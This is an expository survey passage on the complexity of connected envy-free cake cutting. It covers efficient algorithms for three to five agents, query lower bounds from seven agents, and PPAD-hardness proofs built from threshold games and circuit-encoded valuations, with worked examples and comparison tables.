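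When the densities are piecewise constant, the value of a piece is a piecewise linear function of the cuts, so the adjustment needs only additions, subtractions, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis had shown that finding fixed points of such functions is exactly as hard as End-of-Line. Exact connected envy-free division with these densities is therefore in PPAD for any number of agents, and Kawase and colleagues proved that it is PPAD-complete.

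## Connected ε-envy-free pieces for a few agents: easy up to five, hard from seven

Stromquist proved that no finite protocol always finds an exact connected envy-free division for three or more agents, so the mediator has to accept a little envy. Brute force can then always find a division, for example with the step-function method of Brânzei and Nisan. Each agent marks the cake into about 2/ε cells that they value equally. The mediator computes an exact envy-free division for the resulting step functions and moves each cut to the nearest mark. The marks take about 2n/ε queries, which is ten million for five agents and ε = 10⁻⁶.

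An efficient algorithm needs only polynomially many queries in log(1/ε), for a fixed number of agents. In 2022 Brânzei and Nisan conjectured that four agents already need on the order of 1/ε queries. The jump actually comes later. The best known bounds for additive valuations are as follows, ignoring constant factors, which may depend on the number of agents:

| Agents | Enough queries | Necessary queries |
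|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (exact) | – |
| 3 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 4 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 5 | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 6 | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| 7 or more | 1/ε | ε^(−1/3) |

### Three agents

Julius Barbanel and Steven Brams published a moving-knife procedure for three agents in 2004. One agent cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally. If the other two want different pieces, no one envies anyone. If they want the same piece, it slowly shrinks while the first agent keeps the other two pieces equal in her view. The knives stop when one of the other two agents likes another piece just as much.

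Suppose Alice, Carol and Dan share the example cake without Bob. Alice cuts at 0.208 and 0.583. Carol values the right piece at 41.7 percent and the middle one at 37.5 percent, and Dan values the right piece at 73.3 percent, so both want it. Both cuts then move to the right, which shrinks that piece. When they reach 0.214 and 0.607, Carol values the middle and right pieces at 39.3 percent each. She takes the middle piece, and Dan takes the right one, which he still values at 71.4 percent. Alice gets the left piece, which is worth 34.3 percent to her, the same as the middle one and more than the right one.

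A mediator who can only ask queries can find the point where the moving knives would stop by binary search. He picks a value, asks Alice for the two cuts at which the left and middle pieces are both worth that much to her, and checks whether Carol and Dan both still want the right piece. If they do, there is a stopping point further on, and otherwise there is an earlier one. A stretch of cake worth almost nothing to Alice may be worth a lot to Carol, so he has to keep halving until the remaining stretch is worth little to everyone. Brânzei and Nisan show that this method takes O(log(1/ε)) queries.

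Deng, Qi and Saberi found an efficient three-agent algorithm in 2012, for monotone valuations that need not be additive. It uses only evaluation queries, so it needs a known limit L on how fast a piece's value can change as its ends move. It makes O(log²(L/ε)) queries.

Brânzei and Nisan also proved that three agents need at least on the order of log(1/ε) queries. They start from Stromquist's valuations, for which only one pair of cuts works, and widen the two cut points into short intervals that each agent values at a small amount k. As long as the mediator has no mark inside either interval, every division made from the marks leaves somebody with envy of at least 0.01k. The adversary answers each query so that two smaller intervals of the same kind remain, and k shrinks by at most a constant factor each time. The mediator can't get the envy below ε until k is below 100ε, which takes on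 the order of log(1/ε) queries. The same bound holds for any fixed number of agents above three.

### Four agents

The moving-knife procedures for four agents did not give connected pieces. The first used 11 cuts and a later one by Barbanel and Brams used 5, while a connected division has only 3. Alexandros Hollender and Aviad Rubinstein disproved the conjecture of Brânzei and Nisan in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents*.

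Alice first cuts the cake into four pieces that she values equally. If the other three agents have different favourites, the division is envy-free. Otherwise, at least two of them share a favourite. From there, the cuts can move continuously so that Alice's value for her favourite pieces keeps rising and at least one of these conditions always holds:

- Alice is indifferent between her three favourite pieces, and at least two of the others like the remaining piece best.
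- Alice is indifferent between her two favourite pieces, and each of the remaining two pieces is a favourite of at least two of the others. (There are only three others, so at least one of them must be tied.)

Hollender and Rubinstein prove that this movement can end only at an envy-free division. Instead of following it, the mediator can check, for any number α, whether some division meets one of the conditions with Alice's favourite pieces worth α to her. The answer is yes when α is Alice's value for each of the four equal pieces, and no when α = 1, since two separate pieces can't both be worth the whole cake. Binary search finds a value of α where the answer changes, and the division there is nearly envy-free. This takes O(log²(1/ε)) queries for additive valuations and O(log³(1/ε)) evaluation queries for monotone ones. Without monotonicity, four agents need a number of queries that grows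 like a power of 1/ε.

The extra logarithm for additive valuations comes from running one binary search inside another. Mackenzie and Suzuki avoid this by considering only divisions in which two agents can take the two middle pieces as their favourites. These divisions form a curve. If one of them isn't envy-free, the other two agents both want the same end piece. Along the curve, each agent switches exactly once from preferring the right end of the cake to preferring the left end. The mediator finds the four switching points with four binary searches, then finds an envy-free division with at most four more. None of these searches runs inside another, so O(log(1/ε)) queries are enough, which matches the lower bound.

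### Five agents: an anchor and four growing pieces

Two groups published efficient algorithms for five agents in November 2026. One group, Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, reports in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (2026) that every attempt to extend the four-agent method failed. Their own method is easiest to follow with three agents.

The mediator fixes a cut m, the anchor, and divides only the cake to its left. Each of the three agents marks the point that would halve this part for her, and the mediator cuts at the middle mark. If any one agent then dropped out, the other two could share the two pieces without envy. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call such pieces robust.

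The mediator then moves the anchor. When m = 0, everyone wants the piece to the right of the anchor, and when m = 1, nobody does. So at some position in between, nobody strictly prefers that piece, but one agent likes it as much as her favourite of the other two. She takes it, and the other two agents can each take one of the robust pieces.

For Alice, Carol and Dan, this happens at m = 0.826. Alice's mark is at 0.288, Carol's at 0.413 and Dan's at 0.614, so the mediator cuts at 0.413. Dan values the middle and right pieces at 41.7 percent each and takes the right one. Alice gets the left piece, which she values at 53 percent, and Carol gets the middle one, which she values at 41.3 percent. This division is also envy-free, though its cuts are quite different from those of the moving knives.

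With more agents, robust pieces that fill one side of the anchor may not exist. If the anchor is close to the right end of the cake, for example, a piece to its right may be too small for anyone to want. For five agents, the mediator therefore grows four pieces, one from each end of the cake and one from each side of the anchor. He chooses their lengths so that, whichever agent leaves, the other four can share the pieces without envying one another. If one piece grows, the others have to grow with it to stay robust, so there is only one way to enlarge all four until the gap on one side of the anchor closes.

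The mediator now treats the right-hand gap as the fifth piece. At m = 0 this gap is the whole cake, and at m = 1 it is empty. At some anchor in between, nobody strictly prefers the gap, but one agent has it among her favourites. An agent who wants every extra bit of cake never has an empty piece among her favourites, so the right-hand gap isn't empty, and the left-hand gap must be closed. The five pieces then cover the whole cake, and by robustness the other four agents can divide the remaining four pieces without envy.

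This is also a new proof that a connected envy-free division exists for five agents. The proof uses the intermediate value theorem and a limiting argument instead of Sperner's lemma or a fixed-point theorem.

To find the lengths for a given anchor, the mediator tries every pattern of ties between agents and pieces. The number of patterns is fixed. Given a pattern and a length for the first piece, the ties determine the other lengths one after another. This takes O(log²(1/ε)) queries per anchor, and the binary search for the anchor multiplies this by another logarithmic factor, for a total of O(log³(1/ε)) evaluation queries for monotone valuations.

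### Five agents: excess demand in a plane

Mackenzie and Suzuki prove the same bound for monotone valuations, and a bound of O(log²(1/ε)) queries for additive valuations, whose densities may be arbitrarily high. With the pieces numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, they call pieces 2 and 3 private and the others public. The mediator considers only divisions in which two different agents can take the private pieces as their favourites.

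To get such a division, he compares each agent's values for the private pieces with her value for her best public piece. He adjusts the cuts until at least two agents like each private piece as much as their best public one and at most one agent likes it strictly more. Anyone who strictly prefers a private piece can then have one. Each of the other three agents has a public piece among her favourite pieces, so it only remains to check whether they can each take a different one.

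There are four cuts, and this requirement leaves only two of them free to vary, so the divisions form a square. Piece 5 shrinks from the bottom of the square to the top, where it is empty. From left to right, piece 1 grows, piece 4 shrinks and piece 5 stays the same. Piece 1 is empty along the left side, piece 4 is empty along the right side, and both are empty along the bottom.

For each public piece, the excess demand is the number of the three remaining agents who want it, minus one. If all three want piece 5, the excess demands for pieces 1, 4 and 5 are (−1, −1, 2). The division is envy-free when all three excess demands are zero. Three agents compete for three pieces, so the excess demands add up to zero, and we can draw each triple as an arrow in a plane.

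Consider what happens to this arrow on a walk around the square. Nobody wants an empty piece, so at the corners the excess demands are as follows:

| Corner | Non-empty public piece | Excess demand for pieces 1, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bottom corners | 5 | (−1, −1, 2) |
| Top right | 1 | (2, −1, −1) |
| Top left | 4 | (−1, 2, −1) |

Along each side of the square, one piece stays empty, so its excess demand stays at −1 and the arrow can't pass around the far side of zero. Going once around the square therefore turns the arrow exactly once. The number of full turns is the winding number. If it isn't zero, the demands must balance somewhere inside the square or jump past balance between two neighbouring divisions.

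The mediator can now search by bisection. He cuts the square into two halves and computes the winding number of each. The walks around the halves pass along the shared edge in opposite directions, so its contributions cancel and the two numbers add up to one turn. At least one half therefore has a nonzero winding number, and he keeps that half and repeats. Eventually he reaches a cell so small that the divisions at its four corners are almost identical. By Hall's marriage theorem, he can then give every agent a different piece that is her favourite at one of the corners, and so nearly her favourite at all of them.

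With the constants in the proof and ε = 10⁻⁶, the grid needs 2¹⁸⁵ steps along each side, so the mediator can't walk along its edges. But along any row, piece 1 grows, piece 4 shrinks and piece 5 doesn't change, so an agent's preference between any two of them switches at most once. Each of the five agents compares three pairs of these public pieces, so there are at most 15 switches, which divide the row into at most 16 stretches where every agent's favourite public piece stays the same. Since there are five agents and three pieces, some piece is the favourite of at most one agent. Mackenzie and Suzuki correct the demands slightly for each piece's popularity, and the arrow then stays on one side of zero throughout the stretch. The mediator therefore needs to look only at the ends of the stretches and at the switches themselves. For ε = 10⁻⁶, he has to examine at most 186 rows and 9,112 grid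 points.

Both groups found their algorithms with the help of AI. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues got theirs from ChatGPT 6 Astra in two days at the end of October and then spent several weeks simplifying it. Mackenzie and Suzuki used OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, which developed the proofs and wrote most of the manuscript.

### Seven agents: hiding a path in a cake

For seven or more agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki prove that every deterministic protocol needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ queries. The difficulty comes from the problem of finding the last point on a hidden path. The path starts from a known point and visits one point in each of N layers, and each layer has N labelled points. If you probe a point on the path, you learn the previous and next points, but if you probe any other point, you learn only that it isn't on the path.

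Following the path takes N − 1 probes, and jumping ahead doesn't reduce that number. An adversary can answer that every point you guess is off the path, which leaves at least two possible last points after N − 2 probes. Mackenzie and Suzuki convert this problem into a cake-cutting problem in two steps.

The construction starts with two curves in a square. The red curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the blue curve from the top left to the bottom right, so they have to cross. They could cross at any point of the hidden path, but detours in the curves prevent this at every point except the last. The location of their only crossing therefore identifies the end of the path.

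The proof then builds seven additive valuations from the curves. The cake has seven slots of equal length, and each agent values small parts in the middle of two slots very highly, so in any nearly envy-free division she must get one of those two slots. The pairs link the agents in a ring, so either all agents get the first slot of their pair or all get the second. In both cases, each agent can envy the next one in the ring only slightly, and these limits on envy together determine the cuts almost exactly.

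Two of the cuts encode positions on the curves. Let s and t be the distances of these cuts from their usual places, in suitable units, and let S and T be the nearest numbers to s and t between 0 and 1. If R(S) is the point that the red curve has reached at time S and B(T) is the point that the blue curve has reached at time T, the inequalities give

$$(s-S,\;t-T)=\delta\,\bigl(B(T)-R(S)\bigr)+\text{an error of order }\varepsilon,$$

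where δ is the strength with which the curves affect the valuations. If s and t lie between 0 and 1, the left side is zero, so the two points nearly coincide. If s is negative, the left side has a negative first coordinate. But S is then 0, where the red curve is at the left edge of the square, and the blue curve can't be further left. The same reasoning covers the other cases. Anyone who finds an ε-envy-free division can therefore read off where the curves meet and where the path ends.

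Mackenzie and Suzuki show that anyone who can probe the path can answer any evaluation or cut query with a constant number of probes. A protocol with few queries would therefore find the end of the path with few probes, which is impossible, so the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to N. This argument is needed because an exact cut position is a real number, and its digits could in principle contain the whole path, as in the cheating procedure described by Woeginger and Sgall.

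The exponent 1/3 comes from the size of the drawing. The curves run on a grid with about N² steps along each side, so the mediator has to locate their meeting point to within about 1/N². The curves' long detours also force them to move fast, so δ can be only about 1/N if every density is to stay positive. The envy therefore has to be below about 1/N³ for the division to reveal the answer, which makes N about $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$.

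The valuations in this proof have step-function densities that stay between two positive constants that do not depend on ε, so the difficulty does not come from sharp peaks or worthless stretches of cake. The bound also holds for monotone valuations, since additive valuations are monotone. Mackenzie and Suzuki extend it to any larger fixed number of agents by splitting one of the slots into several copies.

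Randomness doesn't help much either. If the adversary chooses the hidden path at random, a guess in a layer the mediator hasn't reached is right with probability only about 1/N. Any randomised protocol that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every cake therefore needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ queries on average for some cakes.

The proof checker Lean has verified the lower bound for deterministic protocols and the upper bounds for four and five agents, but not the lower bound for randomised protocols. Mackenzie and Suzuki also show that the seven-agent problem is computationally hard when the valuations are given as compact programs.

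The contrast between five and seven agents doesn't depend on the details of the query model. For additive valuations, Mackenzie and Suzuki show that a mediator who can evaluate only at earlier cuts, or who can ask only cut queries, can simulate full Robertson–Webb queries with a logarithmic factor more queries. With evaluation queries alone, this works only if the mediator knows a bound on the densities.

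### The bounds at a given precision

This table compares the growth rates, again without constant factors and with logarithms to base 2:

| Growth | Where it appears | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1/ε) | Three and four agents, additive | 20 | 40 |
| log²(1/ε) | Five agents, additive | 397 | 1,589 |
| log³(1/ε) | Five agents, monotone | 7,900 | 63,300 |
| ε^(−1/3) | Lower bound from seven agents | 100 | 10,000 |
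| 1/ε | Brute force | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |

At ε = 10⁻⁶, the "hard" growth rate $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ is smaller than the "easy" rate log²(1/ε). It becomes larger only when ε falls below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹.

Because of the constants, the difference appears only at even smaller ε. The worst-case query counts in Mackenzie and Suzuki's five-agent proof add up to on the order of 10⁸ at ε = 10⁻⁶, more than the 10⁷ that brute force needs. At ε = 10⁻¹², their total is only about three times as large, while brute force needs 10¹³. The seven-agent lower-bound construction requires ε to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ even for the shortest path it allows, which has three layers. The theorem therefore shows that the number of queries any protocol needs must eventually grow like a power of 1/ε, but it doesn't rule out a fast seven-agent protocol at the precisions people would want when dividing land.

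The correct power of 1/ε is unknown. For seven agents, it is between $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ and 1/ε, which at ε = 10⁻¹² is a range from ten thousand to a trillion.

### Six agents

For six agents, nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists. The best known algorithm is brute force, and the best known lower bound is the logarithmic one for three agents. Hollender and Rubinstein showed that the problem with n agents reduces efficiently to the problem with n + 1, so six agents are at least as hard as five and no harder than seven.

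Mackenzie and Suzuki's five-agent method doesn't extend directly to six agents. With two private pieces, four pieces are public, and the excess demands fill a three-dimensional space, where counting the turns of an arrow no longer works. Making three pieces private would make the problem two-dimensional again, but the six agents' favourites can then split evenly among the three public pieces. That leaves no piece that at most one agent prefers, and the mediator can't skip along the rows. Mackenzie and Suzuki also tried AI systems on the six-agent case, without success.

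Six agents could turn out to be easy with additive valuations and hard with monotone ones. An efficient algorithm for monotone valuations would also give one for additive valuations, even those with unbounded densities. But an algorithm for additive valuations might rely on subtracting one piece's value from another's, and the mediator learns nothing from that when values don't add up.

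## Connected pieces with written-out additive valuations: when the description decides the answer

When a mediator has the valuations in writing, how hard it is to find a division into connected pieces depends on how the agents write their valuations down and on whether the number of agents can grow. The query bounds for connected pieces do not settle this question.

### Step functions and a fixed number of agents

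Suppose that each agent describes their density as a step function by listing its breakpoints and heights. Alijani, Farhadi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Envy-free Mechanisms with Minimum Number of Cuts* that, for any fixed number of agents, the mediator can then find an exact connected envy-free division in polynomial time. He first merges all the breakpoints, which divide the cake into segments where every density is constant. If he knew which segment each cut falls in and who gets which piece, he would only have to find numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

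Suppose the mediator guesses that, on the example cake, the first cut x lies in the second quarter, the second cut y lies in the third, and Alice, Bob and Carol get the left, middle and right pieces respectively. Alice then values the left piece at 0.4 + 0.8(x − 1/4) and the middle one at 0.8(y − x). All the other values are also linear in x and y, because each cut stays within its segment. The division is envy-free if x and y satisfy six linear inequalities, one for each ordered pair of agents. Carol's two are 1 − y ≥ x and 1 − y ≥ y − x. Cuts at 0.3 and 0.65 satisfy all six.

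If a guess is wrong, its program has no solution and the mediator tries the next one. Some guess must succeed, because a connected envy-free division always exists. With three agents and ten segments, the two cuts can fall in the same segment in 10 ways and in different segments in 45 ways. That makes 55 placements, and with six ways to assign the pieces there are 330 programs. For n agents and s segments, the number is

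$$\binom{s+n-2}{n-1}\,n!\,.$$

If n is fixed, this grows like a power of s, so the method takes polynomial time. If n can grow, it does not. Here is the count when every agent has three breakpoints:

| Agents | Segments | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 330 |
| 5 | 16 | 465,120 |
| 10 | 31 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Some valuations are easy for any number of agents, such as when each agent values a single interval uniformly and no agent's interval lies strictly inside another's. In the method of Alijani and colleagues, each agent starts with an empty piece at the left end of her interval, and all the pieces grow to the right at the same speed. A piece that runs into the next one pushes it along. When a piece reaches the right end of its owner's interval, she leaves with it, and everyone whose pieces are pushing against hers leaves with theirs. The others start again on the remaining cake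 to the left and right. In the shared-server example, Alice's piece starts at hour 0, reaches Bob's at hour 4 and pushes it until Bob's reaches hour 12, which again gives each of them six hours. The method is also truthful.

### When the number of agents can grow

There is probably no such method for step functions in general. In October 2026, Kawase and colleagues proved that finding a connected ε-envy-free division is PPAD-complete when the number of agents is part of the input. This holds even if ε is written in unary and every density has at most six breakpoints and takes only the heights λ and 2λ, with the same λ for all agents. Earlier proofs of PPAD-hardness needed non-additive valuations. Kawase and colleagues got an initial version of their proof from OpenAI's ChatGPT, then checked, corrected and simplified it.

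The proof translates threshold games into cakes. Christos Papadimitriou and Binghui Peng introduced these games in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021). Arrows between the players show who affects whom, and each player chooses a number from 0 to 1. She wants to choose 1 if the numbers chosen by the players with arrows to her add up to less than 1/2, and 0 if they add up to more. If they add up to exactly 1/2, any number suits her. The players are like neighbours who each buy a ladder only if they can't borrow one.

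Suppose three players form a ring, so that each can borrow only from the one before her. If the first buys a ladder, the second doesn't, so the third does, and then the first should not have bought one. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose 1/2.

In a δ-approximate equilibrium, a player whose total is below 1/2 − δ must choose at least 1 − δ, and a player whose total is above 1/2 + δ must choose at most δ. According to *Pure-Circuit* (2022), by Argyrios Deligkas and three colleagues, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant δ below 1/6, and a simple algorithm solves the problem when δ = 1/6. Kawase and colleagues use δ = 1/12 and games in which each player has at most two incoming arrows.

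### One cut for each player

For a game with s players, the reduction constructs a cake for N = 32(s + 1)² agents, which is 512 agents for the ring of three. The cake consists of N slots of length 40N, one for each agent, and the last step rescales its total length from 40N² to 1. Before rescaling, an agent's density is 1 everywhere except on at most three short stretches with a total length of 6, where it is 2. We call the extra value on these stretches her bonus.

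Every agent therefore values a piece at its length plus at most 6. If one piece were much longer than another, the owner of the shorter piece would envy the owner of the longer one. So in any nearly envy-free division, all the pieces have almost the same length, and each covers almost exactly one slot.

The reduction assigns each player of the game one cut, whose position represents her number. A strip of length 1 lies near the cut's usual place, the boundary between two slots. The player's number is the length of the part of the strip to the left of the cut, so it is 1 if the cut lies to the right of the whole strip and 0 if the cut lies to the left of it.

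Suppose the valuations could force each player's cut to lie left of the slot boundary by 12 times the sum of the numbers of the players with arrows to her. The strip lies between 5.5 and 6.5 left of that boundary, so a sum of 1/2 would put the cut in the middle of the strip. A sum below 5/12 would put the cut less than 5 from the boundary, so her number would be 1. A sum above 7/12 would put it more than 7 away, so her number would be 0. The cuts would then represent an approximate equilibrium.

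One player's number can move another player's cut by changing the lengths of the pieces to the left of that cut. The reduction gives each player v a set of slots. For now, assume that a piece over one of v's slots is shorter by exactly v's number, $z_v$, than a piece over a slot that belongs to no player. For every arrow from v to another player u, the reduction places twelve extra slots of v's to the left of u's cut. The twelve shorter pieces over these slots move the cut left by $12z_v$.

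### Prices that have to be equal

The construction must still force the pieces to have these lengths. Envy-freeness alone determines the lengths only to within about 7, which is far too coarse. The construction must also work for every order in which the mediator might assign the pieces, because every nearly envy-free division has to yield an equilibrium.

Kawase and colleagues solve both problems by giving each piece a notional price equal to its length, plus $z_v$ if the piece belongs to player v's set. They choose the values $z_v$ so that each agent has two target pieces that are equally good buys for her, and no other piece is a better buy. Her targets are the piece over her own slot and the piece over the next slot in a cyclic order that visits all N slots.

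In an exactly envy-free division, each agent values her piece at least as highly as each of her two targets. Its ratio of value to price is no higher than theirs, so its price must be at least the price of each target.

Suppose three pieces have prices 5, 7 and 6 in cyclic order. The agent with targets priced 5 and 7 needs a piece priced at least 7, and so does the agent with targets priced 7 and 6. The agent with targets priced 6 and 5 needs one priced at least 6. These minimums add up to 20, but the three prices add up to only 18. The difference of 2 is the rise from 5 to 7 in the cycle. All three agents can get what they need only if the prices are equal. The argument would fail if each agent had just one target, because the agents could take the pieces over their own slots.

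In general, let $q_i$ be the price of the piece over slot i, π(i) the next slot in the cyclic order, and η the permitted envy on the long cake. Adding up the requirements of all the agents gives

$$\sum_{i}\max\{0,\;q_{\pi(i)}-q_i\}\ \le\ N\eta .$$

The assignment has dropped out because the agents together receive all the pieces. The left side is the total rise in price around the cycle. Going around the cycle includes rising from the lowest price to the highest, so no two prices differ by more than Nη. The reduction takes η = 1/(100N²), so the prices agree to within 1/(100N).

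To make an agent indifferent between her two targets, the reduction usually gives her a bonus of 3 in each of the two slots. This works if both prices exceed the length of the piece by the same amount. The cyclic order visits the slots of a player's set one after another, so that amount changes only at the step into the set and the step out of it. These two steps belong to the agents on either side of the player's cut, who also get a bonus from her strip. The agent on the right has a bonus of 2 in her own slot and one of 3 in the next, and her own piece also contains 1 − $z_v$ of the strip. Apart from length, she therefore values the next piece more by

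$$3-\bigl(2+(1-z_v)\bigr)=z_v ,$$

which is exactly how much more it costs. The position of the cut makes the correction automatically.

If all the prices are nearly equal, each piece in player v's set must be about $z_v$ shorter than a piece that belongs to no set, as we assumed. The errors move a player's cut by at most 1/100, so the numbers read off the cuts form a 1/12-approximate equilibrium. In the ring of three, each total is 1/2, and the three cuts lie near the middles of their strips.

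The result also holds for chores. The reduction then uses a cost density of 3 minus the old density, so the cost density also takes only the values 1 and 2.

### How small the envy has to be

On the rescaled cake, the permitted envy is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{8000N^4},$$

or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 512 agents. These valuations are almost uniform. If the mediator simply cuts the cake into 512 equal lengths, nobody's envy exceeds about 0.03 percent of a fair share, and as in the n³ query bound, only the rest is hard to remove. So the theorem doesn't show that a small but fixed ε, such as 0.01, is hard to reach. It rules out, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, any method whose running time is polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε.

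Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues showed that the exact problem is in PPAD. An exact envy-free division is also ε-envy-free for every ε, so the exact problem is PPAD-complete under the same restrictions.

A linear program also rounds a sufficiently good approximate division to an exact one. The mediator keeps the assignment and the segment containing each cut, and minimizes the largest envy. Let $M$ bound all the numerators and denominators in the agents' step functions, and let $k$ bound the number of steps in each function. *Contiguous Cake Cutting* shows that the minimum envy in this program is a fraction with denominator at most $M^{20kn}$. If the approximate division has envy below $M^{-20kn}$, the minimum is also below $M^{-20kn}$, so it must be zero, the only such fraction that small.

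For Alice, Bob and Carol on the example cake, M is 8 and k is 3, so the bound requires an ε of 8⁻¹⁸⁰. A sharper bound for numbers with a common denominator, here 20, allows an ε of 20⁻¹², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

If ε is written in binary, the mediator can demand a precision of 1/8¹⁸⁰ in a short input, because 8¹⁸⁰ takes only 541 binary digits. Approximate division with step functions is then as hard as exact division. In unary, 8¹⁸⁰ takes more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the mediator can't demand such precision in a short input, and the approximate problem might have been easier. Kawase and colleagues proved that it is still PPAD-complete.

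### Goods on a path

*Contiguous Cake Cutting* proves that finding a connected ε-envy-free division of a cake with step functions and unary ε is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to a problem about indivisible goods. The goods, such as consecutive appointments, lie in a row, and each agent must get an unbroken run of them. Each good is worth 1 to exactly one agent and 0 to everyone else. Javier Marenco and Tomás Tetzlaff proved in 2014 that an envy-free allocation always exists, so the problem is to find one.

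To turn a cake into goods, the mediator can divide each agent's value into k equal parts and place a good that only she wants in the middle of each part. With k = 5, Alice, Bob and Carol get this row, where each letter shows who wants the good:

A C A B C | A B B C A B | C B A C

The bars show an envy-free allocation in which Alice gets the left run, Bob the middle one and Carol the right one. Alice has two of her goods and sees two in Bob's run. Bob has three of his and sees one in each of the other runs. Carol has two of hers and sees two in Alice's run. If the mediator cuts the cake halfway between the goods on either side of each bar, at 0.3375 and 0.6625, the resulting division is also envy-free.

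That is partly luck. Counting goods can misjudge a piece by the value of one good, so the method guarantees only that nobody's envy exceeds 2/k, or 40 percent of the cake for k = 5. Each agent needs 200 goods for ε = 0.01 and two million for ε = 0.000001. The mediator has to list the goods one by one, so this translation takes polynomial time only if ε is written in unary.

The reduction turns goods into a cake by making each good an interval of the same length and spreading each agent's value evenly over the goods she wants. A cut in a nearly envy-free division may fall inside a good, and it then has to move to one end. Only one agent values this good. If her piece borders on it, she gets all of it. Otherwise the reduction goes through the cuts from left to right and chooses an end that doesn't make her envious. Moving a cut can add a little to the next piece, and these additions can accumulate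 over a series of cuts, so the allowed envy ε has to be smaller than the value of a single good by a factor of n.

Cakes made from goods have piecewise uniform densities, and no two agents want the same part. Connected ε-envy-free division is thus PPAD-complete even for these valuations, when agents may want many separate intervals. The problem is easy if each agent wants at most two. One of an agent's two intervals must be worth at least half of the cake to her. The mediator picks that interval for every agent and puts one cut between each neighbouring pair of chosen intervals. Each agent then gets a piece worth at least 1/2 to her, so no other piece can be worth more to her. Kawase and colleagues leave open the case of three intervals each, and the case of two intervals each when different agents' intervals may overlap.

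When several agents can want the same good, an envy-free allocation may not exist. For example, if two agents want the only good, one of them will envy the other. A common relaxation, EFc, requires that no agent would envy another after we remove at most c goods from the other's run. Ayumi Igarashi proved in 2023 that a connected EF1 allocation always exists. But Kawase and colleagues show that finding a connected EFc allocation is PPAD-complete for every fixed c, and even if c grows like the square root of the number of goods. Their proof places so many goods on the cake that any c of them together are worth almost nothing.

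If c is a fixed fraction of the goods, say a tenth, the problem is easy. With ten or more agents, the mediator cuts the row into equal runs, and removing c goods is enough to empty any run. With fewer than ten, he can try every possible allocation.

### Valuations written as circuits

The linear-program method needs a list of all the breakpoints. A valuation with too many breakpoints to list can still have a short description as a circuit, a sequence of arithmetic operations that computes the value of the cake to the left of any point t. The circuits in Mackenzie and Suzuki's hardness proofs can add, subtract, multiply by constants, and take the minimum or maximum of two numbers.

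For example, the smaller of 2t and 2 − 2t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function again to its own result doubles the number of straight segments each time, so 50 applications give a zigzag with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, segments. Dividing the zigzag by 2⁵¹ and adding t gives a valid valuation whose density alternates between 3/2 and 1/2 on about 10¹⁵ strips of cake, and the circuit needs only about 150 operations.

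For three agents with such valuations, the linear-program method would have to try about 4 × 10³⁰ guesses. Its running time is still polynomial in the length of the list of breakpoints, but the circuit is trillions of times shorter than that list. A problem that is easy for listed step functions can therefore be hard for circuits.

Mackenzie and Suzuki classify the circuit version almost completely for a fixed number of agents and ε written in binary. It can be solved in polynomial time for up to five agents, because the efficient searches need only the values of pieces, not the breakpoints. It is UEOPL-hard from seven agents on and PPAD-complete from thirteen on, even for additive valuations. The proof checker Lean has verified the circuit constructions for both hardness results.

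The proof for seven agents reuses the valuations from the query lower bound, which encode a red and a blue curve that have to cross. In the query model, the proof can hide the curves from the mediator. Here he has a full description of them, so finding the crossing must be hard even for someone who can inspect that description. The proof therefore uses the Jordan curve problem, in which two short circuits compute the positions of two walkers on a grid at any given time. The walkers move between opposite corners, as the curves do, and the task is to find a grid point that both visit. The grid can have 2¹⁰⁰ points along each side, so following the walkers step by step would take too long. In *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves* (2026), Hollender, Maystre and Risse prove that the problem is UEOPL-hard.

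The walkers' circuits compute with true and false, but the valuations must change continuously along the cake, so Mackenzie and Suzuki interpolate between neighbouring times. Near a given time, they replace "true" with a weight w that shrinks to zero as the point moves to a neighbouring time, and "false" with 0. "And" becomes the smaller of two numbers, "or" the larger, and "not" subtracts a number from w. Each step of the circuit then produces w times its correct value, counting true as 1 and false as 0. They run this separately for even and odd times and add the results.

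For thirteen agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki start from a PPAD-complete problem about a grid with three colours. A small circuit computes the colour of any grid point, the colours on the boundary follow a fixed pattern, and the task is to find a small square with all three colours at its corners. They replace each colour with an arrow pointing in one of three directions. Two cuts represent a point on the grid, and in a nearly envy-free division, a small step along the local arrow must leave this point almost unchanged. This is possible only where the arrows cancel, which requires all three colours.

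An arrow can be misread when the point lies between two rows of the grid. The valuations therefore combine readings of the arrows at three slightly different addresses. At least two of these readings are always correct, and they outweigh a wrong third. Five more cuts control the readings.

Both proofs use the price argument of Kawase and colleagues, with a cycle through only seven or thirteen slots. In the October reduction, each agent's valuation has at most six breakpoints, so representing a larger game takes more agents. With circuits, the number of agents stays the same, and a few very detailed valuations encode the whole problem.

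The hardness for a fixed number of agents depends on writing ε in binary. The number of ways to cut at the agents' marks, all of which the brute-force method may have to try, grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{n-1}$. This is polynomial in the length of the input if n is fixed and ε is in unary. The following table shows where the notation for ε makes a difference:

| Valuations | Number of agents | ε in unary | ε in binary |
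|---|---|---|---|
| Listed step functions | any fixed number | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Listed step functions | part of the input | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Circuits | up to 5 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Circuits | 6 | polynomial time | unknown |
| Circuits | 7 to 12 | polynomial time | UEOPL-hard |
| Circuits | any fixed number from 13 | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |

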